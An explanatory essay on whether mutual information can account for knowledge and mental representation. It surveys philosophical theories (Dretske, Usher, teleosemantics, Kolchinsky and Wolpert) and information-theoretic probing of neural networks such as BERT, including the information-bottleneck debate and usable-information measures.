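In Flint's test case, a computer with a camera sits inside a shipping container, scans it for a certain object, and records the object's location in memory. To measure the mutual information, an investigator would have to run the scene many times with the object in different places. If there are eight equally likely places, a computer that always finds the object starts each run with no information about the object's position and ends with 3 bits. The investigator could measure this increase from the machine's physical state, without knowing how the machine encodes positions or even that it is a computer.

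Light from the object also reaches other surfaces, including the computer's case. Each photon that hits the case can excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so the case gradually picks up traces of where the object is. Measured by mutual information, the case may "know" as much as the computer. Flint adds that any object has perfect mutual information with itself. He concludes that gaining information is necessary but not sufficient for gaining knowledge, because mutual information doesn't measure whether the information is useful and accessible.

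Some readers defended the measure. One expected the case's information to disappear if the investigator measured less precisely, since it depends on very subtle physical differences. Coarse-graining does remove fragile traces, but the investigator has to choose a grain fine enough to preserve the differences between positions stored in the computer's memory, which are also invisible to the naked eye.

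Another reader argued that the traces are informative only to someone who already knows what else affected the light, and that anyone with a realistic amount of uncertainty would find them noisy. But noise can average out. Suppose the object is equally likely to be at either end of the container, and each spot on the case indicates the correct end 51% of the time. One spot carries about 0.0003 bit. If the errors are independent, the majority of 10,000 spots is right about 98% of the time, so together they carry more than 0.8 bit. The objection therefore holds only if disturbances affect many spots in the same way.

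A third reader was willing to call all mutual information "knowledge" in a broad sense and then define richer kinds. The reader proposed that information is accessible relative to a goal if it makes the object carrying it better at reaching that goal. The computer's record is accessible in this sense if it guides a robot arm to the recorded object, but the traces on the computer's case are not. Flint liked the idea but replied that someone would then have to define a goal. The distinction matters to him in practice because he might switch off his robot vacuum cleaner if it had acquired a sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, but would worry less if it had only recorded some videos of people.

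### Dretske's definition

Forty years earlier, the philosopher Fred Dretske had tried to explain meaning in terms of information. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, summarise his 1981 definition. Given certain background conditions, a state R carries information about S if

P(S|R) = 1 and P(S) < 1.

In other words, S is certain if R occurs, but the background conditions alone do not make it certain.

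If a state can represent a dog only by carrying information that guarantees a dog is present, it can never be in error. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, holds that any theory of representation must explain how a state can be about a dog when a cat caused it. Piccinini and Scarantino treat the possibility of error as the key difference between representation and the "natural information" that smoke carries about fire. For example, the words "there is smoke" represent smoke even when there isn't any.

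Dretske tried to allow for misrepresentation by claiming that it can occur only after a learning period. Artiga and Sebastián doubt that this helps, because the same difficulties seem to reappear within the learning period. They also point out that hardly any two states in nature are connected with certainty.

Mutual information can be high even when a signal is sometimes wrong, but it is an average and doesn't show what any single state means. *Pondering computation in the real world* describes a one-year-old who can say only "cat" and "not cat". She is right 99% of the time, but occasionally she calls her father a cat. If half the things she sees are cats and she errs equally often on both kinds, her words carry 0.92 bit about whether something is a cat. As with the labels on the half adder's lights, swapping the two words would not change this figure.

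We can calculate the contribution of a single pairing of a word x with a thing y:

log₂ [P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))].

A child's utterance of "cat" scores 0.99 bit when she says it to a cat and −5.6 bits when she says it to her father. The negative score indicates an error only if we have already decided that the word is about cats.

If carrying information were enough for representing, a state would also represent too many things. Eliasmith notes that the causes of his "dog" state include the photons that hit his retina and the dog's ancestors. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of activity in the eye's light-sensitive cells, which makes it more likely that the sun is out, but also that the shops are open.

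### Choosing the strongest correlate

In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), the psychologist Marius Usher proposes that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, whatever caused it on a particular occasion. Artiga and Sebastián state his theory as two inequalities. R represents S if

P(R|S) > P(R|S′) for every other thing S′, and

P(S|R) > P(S|R′) for every other inner state R′.

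For a state R to represent S, S must set off R more reliably than anything else does, and R must be a better sign of S than any other state is. Suppose an animal has one state that responds to dogs and another that responds to mammals in general. Even if dogs set off the mammal state more reliably than other mammals do, the mammal state does not represent dogs, because the dog state is a better sign of them.

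Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that this account handles nervous animals that raise many false alarms. For example, suppose a predator is nearby 1% of the time, and an animal's alarm state occurs in 90% of those cases and in 10% of the others. Only one alarm in twelve is correct. But the alarm is more likely when a predator is nearby than when none is (90% against 10%), and a predator is more likely to be nearby when the animal is alarmed than when it is calm (8.3% against 0.1%). The alarm state therefore represents a predator, even though it is usually wrong. Usher regards such mistakes as a normal result of noisy processing in the brain, not as malfunctions.

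In Eliasmith's similar theory, a neural state represents the causally related events that have the highest statistical dependence on it under all stimulus conditions. Neuroscientists often look for the stimulus that makes a neuron respond most strongly, and both theories fit this practice.

Artiga and Sebastián object that these theories cannot account for some systematic mistakes. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, so predators avoid it. Suppose a predator's "bee" state occurs for 60% of the bees it sees and 60% of the droneflies. Bees then set off the state no more reliably than droneflies do, so the theories imply that the state does not represent bees. If droneflies matched the predator's idea of a bee even better than bees do, the theories would imply that the state represents droneflies. It would then be hard to explain why the predator avoids harmless food.

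They also object that content would depend on how common each insect is, so killing some bees could change what a predator's state means. This objection seems weaker to me, because P(R|bee) and P(R|dronefly) stay the same however many bees there are. The theory fails here because droneflies mimic bees so well, and it would fail even if droneflies were rare.

Usher's defender could say that the state represents anything that looks like a bee. But this reply is open to another of Artiga and Sebastián's objections, that the strongest correlate is usually too close to the brain to be what the state represents. Their example is a brain area that most researchers take to represent faces. Its activity probably correlates better with earlier neural activity on the path from the eye than with faces.

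The data-processing inequality implies that if a face affects a brain state only through its appearance, the state can't carry more mutual information about the face than about the appearance. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a face is present, the appearance matches the truth 90% of the time, and the brain state matches the appearance 90% of the time. The state then carries 0.53 bits about the appearance but only 0.32 bits about the face. If the chain has more steps between the appearance and the brain state, the state carries at least as much information about each step as about the one before it.

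Eliasmith tries to exclude earlier brain states by requiring that no internal computation account for the correlation between a state and what it represents. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this requirement may be circular, because many researchers define computation in terms of representation. The requirement also fails to exclude photons, and it wrongly excludes brain states that are about other parts of the brain or body.

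Usher's theory also has trouble because it counts only the strongest match as representation. Different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same response in the eye, and a state caused by two such mixtures should represent both. Under the theory, it represents only the one that causes it slightly more reliably. Similarly, if visual and auditory areas both track a moving object, only the better tracker represents its path. Allowing ties would accommodate some of these cases, but then a predator that confuses bees with droneflies would have a state that correctly represents either insect, so its confusion would no longer count as a mistake.

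In *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, Weissglass (2020) offers a more recent theory, based on how much a state R reduces the surprise of each candidate S for what it represents. If surprise means Shannon's −log P(S), the reduction is log [P(S|R)/P(S)]. By Bayes' rule, this ranks the candidates for a given R in the same order as P(R|S) does, so a perfect mimic would still score the same as a bee.

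Artiga and Sebastián's most general objection applies to every theory that determines what a state represents by comparing its correlates. The comparison may show what a state represents if it represents anything. But nearly every physical state has a strongest correlate, including a trace on a computer's case, and that gives no reason to call the trace a representation.

### Function and use

One way to exclude the case is to ask what a state is for. Dretske moved in this direction in 1988 with a theory based on learning. Suppose a state of a rat's brain occurs when a tone sounds, and pressing a lever during the tone delivers food. Learning connects the state to lever-pressing because the state indicated the tone. The state then has the function of indicating the tone, and it misrepresents if something else sets it off. The traces in the case have no such function, because nothing made them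 control any behaviour.

It is still hard to say exactly what the state represents. If a slightly different sound later triggers the state, we can say that the rat has mistaken that sound for the tone. But we can also say that the state's function was always to indicate sounds roughly like the tone, so the rat has made no mistake.

Teleosemantics uses natural selection in much the same way. When a small dark spot crosses a frog's view, the frog snaps at it. This response helped the frog's ancestors because the spots were often flies, so on this theory the frog's state represents a fly even when the spot is a pellet someone has tossed. Usher replies that the frog's evolutionary history does not single out flies, because flies, dark moving dots and nutrients went together in the past, and what helped the frogs survive was nutrition. The theory also seems to imply that a male hoverfly misrepresents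 if he chases an infertile female, which Usher finds implausible. He also argues that the theory does not yet account for learned concepts such as "football" or concepts of things that don't exist, such as angels.

Usher also objects to basing representation on history. He cites experiments in which monkeys learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then had to attend to a different feature. Some neurons that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs. By his account they now represent long-legged animals, but a theory based on history might still count them as representing cats. A defender could answer that retraining gives a neuron a new function. Usher replies that current performance would then determine what the neuron represents. Another objection uses the Swampman thought experiment, in which a creature forms by chance in a swamp with a brain exactly like a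 person's. Some teleosemanticists accept that it would have no beliefs because it has no history. Usher thinks it would mean water by "water" as long as it could identify water as well as we can.

Artiga and Sebastián nevertheless think that function is the most promising addition. It explains why a predator's state can represent bees when most of the insects that set it off are droneflies, and it may also explain why a state represents a face rather than earlier brain activity. They admit that function might then explain most of what a state represents, leaving it unclear what information contributes. The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives both function and information a role. On his view, roughly, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains how the system succeeds at tasks it evolved or learned to perform.

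Another post in Flint's series, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tests for use without relying on history. Suppose a go-kart uses a camera to plan each turn, and a right turn is instantly replaced with a left turn just as the go-kart enters it. The go-kart will do worse than if it had approached the left turn normally, because it has already committed to the right. A simpler go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall does equally well either way. If the simpler one also records all its sensor data, it may have more mutual information with the track than the go-kart that plans, but swapping the turn still makes no difference to its driving.

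Flint then gives a counterexample to his own test. A ship's crew makes an accurate map of a coastline, and the ship sinks before anyone uses it. Nobody's actions depend on the map, but it seems strange to deny that it contained knowledge. A commenter suggested separating what a region contains from what a particular agent can get out of it, and pointed out that someone could recover the go-kart's data recorder just as they could recover the map. The two may differ only in degree, since a sailor can use the map at once but a driver would need a lot of computation to get the shape of the track from raw sensor data.

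### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, look for a goal that a system has without anyone assigning it, and choose continued existence. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to keep existing. To measure it:

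1. Choose a system, an environment, a length of time and a probability distribution over their starting states.
2. Let the two run together, and measure the system's "viability" at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use its negative entropy, because a living thing can occupy only a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take.
3. Run them again with part of the starting correlation scrambled. To do this, group some states of the environment together, so that the system's state no longer distinguishes between them.
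4. Find the grouping that removes the most mutual information while leaving the final viability unchanged.

If X is the system's starting state, Y the environment's and φ a grouping, the semantic information is

S = min I(X;φ(Y)),

where the minimum is over all groupings that leave viability unchanged.

Swapping rocks between fields has little effect on how many crumble within a year, so the information a rock has about its field does almost nothing to keep it intact. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean also has little effect on how long it lasts. But a bird that has hidden food in one forest and wakes up in another is more likely to starve, because its memories of where the food is are useless there.

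In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example, food lies in one of five locations in a row, each equally likely. An agent starts in the middle, at location 3, with perfect information about where the food is. At each step it moves towards the food, and it eats if the food is at its own location or the next one. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy state that stands for death.

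The agent starts with log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of mutual information with the food. If the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so the differences between these locations don't matter to its survival. Grouping them leaves three cases, with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and an entropy of 1.37 bits. This is the semantic information, about 60% of the total. Scrambling all 2.32 bits would raise the agent's final entropy by 22.1 bits.

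The method also defines the meaning of each of the agent's starting states as the probabilities of the food's locations, given that state, after the harmless scrambling.

| Location stored in the agent | Where the food may be after scrambling | Semantic information in this state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.32 bits |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4, equally likely | 0.74 bit |
| 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |

The agent has separate states for locations 2, 3 and 4, but all three mean only that the food is within reach.

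Unlike mutual information, this definition is directional. A bacterium that swims towards food has semantic information about the surrounding liquid, but the liquid has none about the bacterium, because only the bacterium's survival counts. The definition also separates the value of information from the energy needed to acquire it. If a source of a million joules is in one of two equally likely places and a system has time to reach only one, knowing the right place gains it 500,000 joules on average. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's accounting, acquiring that bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, which is negligible in comparison.

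Their treatment of error is less convincing. They say that a system misrepresents when its information harms its viability, as when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away. But that bacterium may be detecting the food correctly and responding badly. A bird that remembers most of its caches correctly but gets one wrong has made a mistake, even though its memories help it survive overall. The score for a single pairing of states could be negative for that mistake, as it was for the child who called her father a cat.

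The result also depends on the scientist's choice of viability function, system, timescale and starting probabilities, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge. They suggest that one could instead choose the settings that maximise semantic information. They also concede that a system can have low entropy without being in a state that keeps it going. If a system has information about two equally good sources of food but can reach only one, scrambling its information about either leaves its viability unchanged, so the meaning of its states may not be unique.

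The definition correctly gives the computer's casing in Flint's container a score of zero, but the computer itself also scores zero unless its survival depends on finding the object. We could replace survival with success at finding the object, but this would assign the computer a goal from outside, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert set out to avoid. They also leave open which internal representations, if any, a system uses. Their definition identifies which correlations matter to the survival of a whole system, and a person can represent many things that don't affect their survival, such as the rings of Saturn.

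### Thinking of a cat when no cat is there

In *Pondering computation in the real world*, Adam Shai raises a puzzle that affects all these accounts. He imagines retraining AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to output a number near 1 for a cat and near 0 for anything else, and asks whether anything inside the network makes 1 mean "cat" or whether that meaning depends on someone outside it. When a commenter mentioned tools that find cat features within a network, Shai replied that researchers identify such features by comparing the network's activity with pictures they already know to be of cats. Neuroscientists do the same with brains. But when Shai thinks with his eyes closed, nobody inside his head can compare his brain activity with the images on his retina, so he asks where "cat" comes from when no cat is there.

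Mutual information is a property of an ensemble, so a state can correlate with cats in general even when no cat is present. On Usher's theory, a thought of a cat has its meaning because cats are its most likely cause. The brain doesn't have to calculate this correlation, any more than a thermometer has to calculate its correlation with the temperature.

Using mutual information to test for representation requires choosing the right ensemble of situations. Suppose cats are present half the time, and that when a person's eyes are open, their "cat" state always matches whether a cat is there, giving 1 bit of mutual information. When their eyes are closed, the state occurs half the time regardless of whether a cat is nearby, giving 0 bits. If their eyes are closed half the time, the mutual information across both situations is only 0.19 bit. To say that the state means "cat" in both, we have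 to use the correlation found when the eyes are open to interpret the state when they are closed, and mutual information gives no reason to do so.

A theory based on function can explain why the state still represents cats when the eyes are closed. If it came to control behaviour because it indicated cats, it keeps that function. The food-hiding bird suggests another explanation, since its memories of food it can't see help it find the food later. Neither explanation extends easily to Shai's other example, in which he is meditating and finds himself imagining an elephant in a top hat, dancing and singing a Taylor Swift song. No such elephant has existed, so none has caused a brain state or affected anyone's survival. The parts of the thought may get their meanings from past encounters with elephants, hats and songs, but we would still need to explain how the brain combines them into a thought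 about this elephant.

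## Measuring information inside a neural network

Shai asked whether anything inside AlexNet makes a 1 mean "cat". Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a living brain, but researchers can read every number inside an artificial network and run it on as many pictures as they like. Artificial networks are therefore a good place to find out how much we can learn from mutual information.

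A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit, or artificial neuron, in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The layer's outputs, called activations, become the input to the next layer. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network's answers are mostly right.

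Calculating the mutual information between a layer's activations and the presence of a cat is a poor way to test whether the layer represents cats, because a network with random weights can get the same score as a trained one.

### Random weights and encrypted documents

When a network processes a picture of a cat, a layer's activations depend on the cat only through the picture, so by the data-processing inequality they can't carry more information about the cat than the picture does. If the layer never gives two different pictures the same activations, they carry exactly as much. This can be true of an untrained network too, because random weights usually give different pictures different activations.

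Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this argument to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding depends on the rest of the sentence as well as on the word. Let X be a sentence, R its embeddings and Y a grammatical property, such as whether a certain word is a noun. If no two words in context ever get exactly the same embedding, someone could in principle work out the sentence from the embeddings. BERT processes X into R, and undoing BERT processes R back into X, so the data-processing inequality applies in both directions:

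I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;R) ≥ I(Y;X).

The two quantities are therefore equal. The proof doesn't depend on what BERT has learned. Pimentel and colleagues point out that even embeddings drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost certainly all be different. A table that gives every word in every sentence its own random numbers thus has as much information about grammar as BERT. (They ignore the limited precision of numbers in a real computer.)

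*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares an encrypted document with a readable copy. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because the measure ignores the enormous work needed to break the cipher. Most ciphers have short keys, and for a long document usually only one key produces readable text, so the encrypted version still determines the topic. The one-time pad is an exception because its key is as long as the message.

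Pimentel and colleagues concluded that searching embeddings for grammar makes little sense if mutual information is the measure, because the answer is known in advance. Hewitt and colleagues concluded instead that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate.

### What probes measure

Researchers usually look for a property in a network by training a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations. A probe also gives an estimate of mutual information. If q is the probe, and H_q(Y|R) is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer, then

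I(Y;R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|R).

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. Many researchers preferred simple probes because a complex one might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Pimentel and colleagues replied that, for mutual information, learning the task and revealing what the network encodes are the same thing.

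They then compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same embedding in every sentence, on eleven languages. In English, a word's part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe reduced this to 0.23 bit with BERT's embeddings and 0.39 bit with fastText's, so context removed only another 0.16 bit of uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bit of uncertainty and fastText left 0.23 bit.

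The true mutual information can't follow this pattern. BERT's embedding determines the word, and the word determines its fastText embedding, so BERT's embedding must contain at least as much information as fastText's. The probes had too few examples to learn how to extract it, so in practice even the most powerful ones measured something other than mutual information.

Context mattered more when the probe had to identify a word's grammatical role, such as "love" being the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues add that with perfect probes the comparison would measure a property of the language rather than of BERT. It would give I(Y;X|W), where W is the word alone, which is how much information the rest of the sentence adds about the word's grammatical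 role once the word is known.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

A similar problem affected a well-known attempt to explain how networks learn. In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that a good layer should act as an information bottleneck, keeping what the input reveals about the correct label and discarding everything else. If X is the input, Y the label and R a layer's activations, the ideal layer minimises

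I(X;R) − β I(R;Y),

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth. A picture of a cat contains a great deal of information about the lighting and the furniture, for example, and a cat detector does not need most of it.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea in 2017 on a small artificial problem with 4,096 possible inputs, each 12 binary digits long, about half of which had the label 1. They trained networks from 50 different random starting points and calculated how much information each layer held about the input and about the label as training went on. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the remaining thousands of passes, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression, and thought it largely explained why deep networks work well on examples they haven't seen.

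Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of the training method, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step. After about 350 passes through the training data, the random differences between batches became larger than the average adjustment. The weights then drifted at random among settings that gave good answers, and this drift, they argued, erased irrelevant details of the input.

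Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment using the original code and got the same result. The original networks applied tanh to each unit's total, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Compression disappeared when Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, a common choice in practice, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

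They explained the difference between tanh and ReLU networks with a single unit, whose activations they sorted into equal intervals, or bins, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had done. As training makes the weights larger, a tanh unit's output moves close to −1 or 1 for nearly all inputs, so almost every activation lands in one of the two end bins and the measured information falls to about 1 bit. A ReLU unit's positive outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading out as the weights grow, and the measured information keeps rising.

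Saxe and colleagues also trained tanh networks on the whole dataset at each step, which removes the randomness from the updates, and the networks still compressed. Compression also did not track performance. Some networks did well on new examples without compressing, while tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed and overfitted. In a task where 70 of 100 inputs were irrelevant, the network did lose information about those inputs, which resembles the original idea. However, it lost this information while learning the task, and its total information about the input did not fall.

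The argument became heated. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a later study of the same question, quotes a claim, made in response to Saxe and colleagues, that they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly".

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the measured rise and fall in information came from the bins used to estimate it. A tanh network with no internal randomness gives different activations to different inputs for almost any choice of weights, even when its later layers are narrower. Every layer of the original network therefore had 12 bits of information about the input, the entropy of 4,096 equally likely cases, before, during and after training. For continuous inputs, the true value is infinite. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the measured curves flattened out at 12 bits.

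The binned estimates had still reflected a real change. To study it, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every unit, which makes the mutual information finite and allows it to vary. A network that classifies handwritten digits made about 50 errors with or without a small amount of noise, so the noisy networks were reasonable substitutes for ordinary ones. Their simplest example is a single noisy tanh unit with four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only the last has a different label. If the noise is small and the four outputs are far apart, the output carries 2 bits of information about the input. Training pushes the three outputs with the same label together. The information falls to 1.5 bits when two of them merge, and to 0.81 bits when the third joins them.

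During training, the activations for inputs with the same label form clusters. Binned estimates of mutual information fall because clustered activations occupy fewer bins. But Goldfeld and colleagues did not find that clustering improves a network. When they constrained the weights so that units rarely reached −1 or 1, compression vanished and accuracy on new examples rose from 97% to 98%.

Binning doesn't even detect clusters in larger networks. For the digit-reading network, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit, one for negative activations and one for positive. The layers had so many units that nearly all of the 10,000 images still produced a unique pattern, and the estimate stayed close to its maximum of 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training.

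Researchers have kept looking for compression with other methods. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to the activations and found compression in some ReLU networks but not others. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which defends the original theory, cites a study in which ReLU networks compressed only if the training method penalised large weights. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a study that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier. However, *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) holds that the compression in tanh networks was not a genuine effect on information.

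*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) judges many of the earlier analyses unreliable, even on whether compression happens. It avoids much of the difficulty by studying networks with only binary activations, in cases where the mutual information can be estimated reliably, and concludes that compression doesn't necessarily mean better performance on new examples. Researchers still use the bottleneck idea. For example, *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes the training of large language models as a form of lossy compression.

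Training moved some activations closer together and others further apart. This geometric change is the interesting one for a theory of representation, but mutual information doesn't depend on the distances between activations unless someone adds noise or groups the activations into bins.

### Information that a limited reader can extract

The encrypted document suggests a repair. Its topic is of no use to a reader who can't break the cipher, so we could count only the information that a certain kind of reader can extract. Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2020. They called it V-information, where V is the family of predictors that the reader may use. Hewitt and colleagues define the uncertainty that remains about Y, for a reader of R, as

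H_V(Y|R) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[R](Y), over every predictor f in V,

where f[R](Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct answer after seeing R. The usable information is then

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only simple ones, it is what a simple probe estimates.

Suppose a and b are independent fair bits and Y is a XOR b, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One layer stores the code (a, b), and another stores (a, b, a XOR b). Both codes determine Y, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with it.

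Now suppose the reader is linear. It calculates a score, w₁a + w₂b + c, and converts the score into a probability that Y is 1, with a score of zero meaning 50%. To favour the right answer every time, it needs negative scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But each pair of scores adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which can't be both negative and positive. The reader does best by answering 50% every time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and so 0 bits of usable information. With the second code, it can base its score on the third number alone and make the probability of the right answer arbitrarily close to 1, which gives 1 bit of usable information.

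The second layer only processes the first, yet the usable information rises from 0 to 1. The data-processing inequality does not hold for limited readers, so the measure can reflect the processing a network does. If the reader is restricted to fast programs, the measure could also distinguish multiplication from factoring, which mutual information can't.

Usable information can also change when a code is relabelled. The code (a, a XOR b) is a one-to-one relabelling of (a, b), so both codes have the same mutual information with any other variable. But the linear reader can extract 1 bit about the XOR from (a, a XOR b) and none from (a, b).

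The drawback is that the result now depends on the reader as well as the network:

| Reader | Usable bits about the XOR in (a, b) | In (a, b, a XOR b) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the first number | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | 0 | 1 |
| Linear, with a cut-off | 0.31 | 1 |
| Linear, but may first multiply a by b | 1 | 1 |
| Unrestricted | 1 | 1 |

The reader with a cut-off gives one probability when its score is above a threshold and another when it is below. For example, it can test whether at least one bit is 1, which matches the XOR in three cases out of four. Most people would call this reader linear too, so "the information that a linear reader can extract" isn't precise enough to determine a number.

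An untrained layer can also create usable information. Suppose a layer passes on a and b and adds one ReLU unit whose random weights happen to be 1 and −1. The unit's output is a − b if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. A linear reader can then calculate

a XOR b = b − a + 2 × max(0, a − b),

so it gets the full bit. Any unit whose two weights have opposite signs will do, though the reader's own weights have to change to match. If each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one of ten random units will have opposite signs 99.9% of the time. A high score with a simple reader is therefore no proof that the network learned anything about the property. It needs to be compared with the score of an untrained network of the same shape.

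### Controls and baselines

Other repairs are meant to separate what the probe learns from what the network provides. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, in which each word is given a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Since the tags follow no rule, a probe can do well only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and preferred probes with high selectivity.

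Pimentel and colleagues objected that judging probes against a control task favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The best possible probe for a control task is a look-up table. They also thought the control task was unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one random tag in the control task.

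Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring memorisation in bits. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have a network's activations, and the sender wants to transmit the correct label for each one. The sender can first transmit a probe, then only the corrections for its mistakes. The total length of the message is the minimum description length. For example, a probe that had memorised random tags for 10,000 words, with 16 equally likely tags, would take about 40,000 bits to describe, since each tag takes 4 bits. A probe that uses a simple pattern in the activations would take far fewer. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Voita and Titov found that the exact form of the probe mattered less with this method. Researchers still have to choose a family of probes and a way of describing them.

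Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, deals with a different problem. Researchers often subtract the score of a baseline, such as the word alone, from the score of the activations. But suppose a layer stores a word's part of speech only when the word by itself leaves it in doubt. Most words are unambiguous, so the layer would score lower than the baseline, even though it has worked out exactly what the baseline lacks. The remedy is to give the baseline, B, to both probes:

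I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R).

In the half adder, for example, let Y be the green light, B the first switch and R the second. Neither switch alone gives any information about the light, so subtracting one score from the other gives zero. A reader that can calculate an exclusive-or gains 1 bit about Y from R once it has B, but a linear reader gains nothing.

Hewitt and colleagues tried conditional probing on ELMo, an older language model with one layer that processes words individually and two that use context. Previous work had found that the first contextual layer contained more information about parts of speech than the second. The two layers scored 0.20 and 0.16 bits with ordinary subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits with conditional probing, which halved the gap. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with twelve contextual layers, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in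 the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself faded. The results for names and sentence sentiment hardly changed.

The same method could use an untrained network as the baseline. The score would then be the extra information that a reader gets from the trained network's activations when it already has the untrained network's activations.

### A reader that has to learn

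Usable information is defined by the best predictor in a family, however many examples someone would need to find it. In the Turkish test the number of examples made the difference. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, therefore made the data part of the measure. Their reader starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a set of N examples, d. Its Bayesian mutual information is

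I_θ(R → Y | d) = H_θ(Y|d) − H_θ(Y|R,d).

Each term is the reader's average surprise at the correct answers. The probabilities come from the reader's beliefs, but the average is over what actually happens.

This helps with the child who thinks 7 × 8 is equally likely to be 54 or 56. Her surprise at the correct answer is 1 bit. Suppose she looks at a calculator and then gives 90% probability to whichever of the two numbers it displays. If the calculator works, her surprise falls to 0.15 bit, so she gains 0.85 bit. If it displays 54 or 56 at random, her average surprise rises to 1.74 bits, so her average gain is −0.74 bit. The score therefore shows whether the calculator works, even for a single fixed problem, but calculating it requires someone else to know the correct answer.

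A network can mislead a reader in the same way. Pimentel and Cotterell found that, with very few examples, a probe could do worse with BERT's embeddings than without them, because it fitted accidental patterns in their many numbers. With plenty of English examples, embeddings from ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, gave the best results. Under suitable conditions, the Bayesian measure approaches the usable information for the reader's family of predictors as the number of examples grows without limit. If that family includes the true relationship, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information, and the untrained network again scores as well as the trained one.

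### Choosing the reader

All these repairs require choosing a reader, and that choice can determine the result in advance. If the reader is weak enough, no layer counts as containing any information, while a strong enough reader makes every lossless layer count as containing all the information in the input. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of a family of readers as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property, and deliberately avoid saying which family is correct. On this view, a linear probe tests whether the network stores the property linearly. If the probe fails, the network may still store the property in another way.

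In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) suggest a less arbitrary choice, which is to give the probe the same design as the part of the network that receives the activations. BERT is a transformer, a kind of network in which components called attention heads control how much each word draws on every other word. No other components take in more than one word at a time. Pimentel and colleagues wanted to find out how much grammar a transformer could use when combining words, so they trained a probe built exactly like an attention head to recover a sentence's syntax tree, which shows which words depend on which.

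Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. Their probe extracted at most 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. A more restricted probe, like those in some earlier studies, extracted at most 23 bits. By the data-processing argument, an untrained network with BERT's design has the same 31.2 bits, but the probe could not recover most of the tree from it. Usable information therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one, at least for syntax trees and this probe. They found the same pattern in Basque, Tamil and Turkish.

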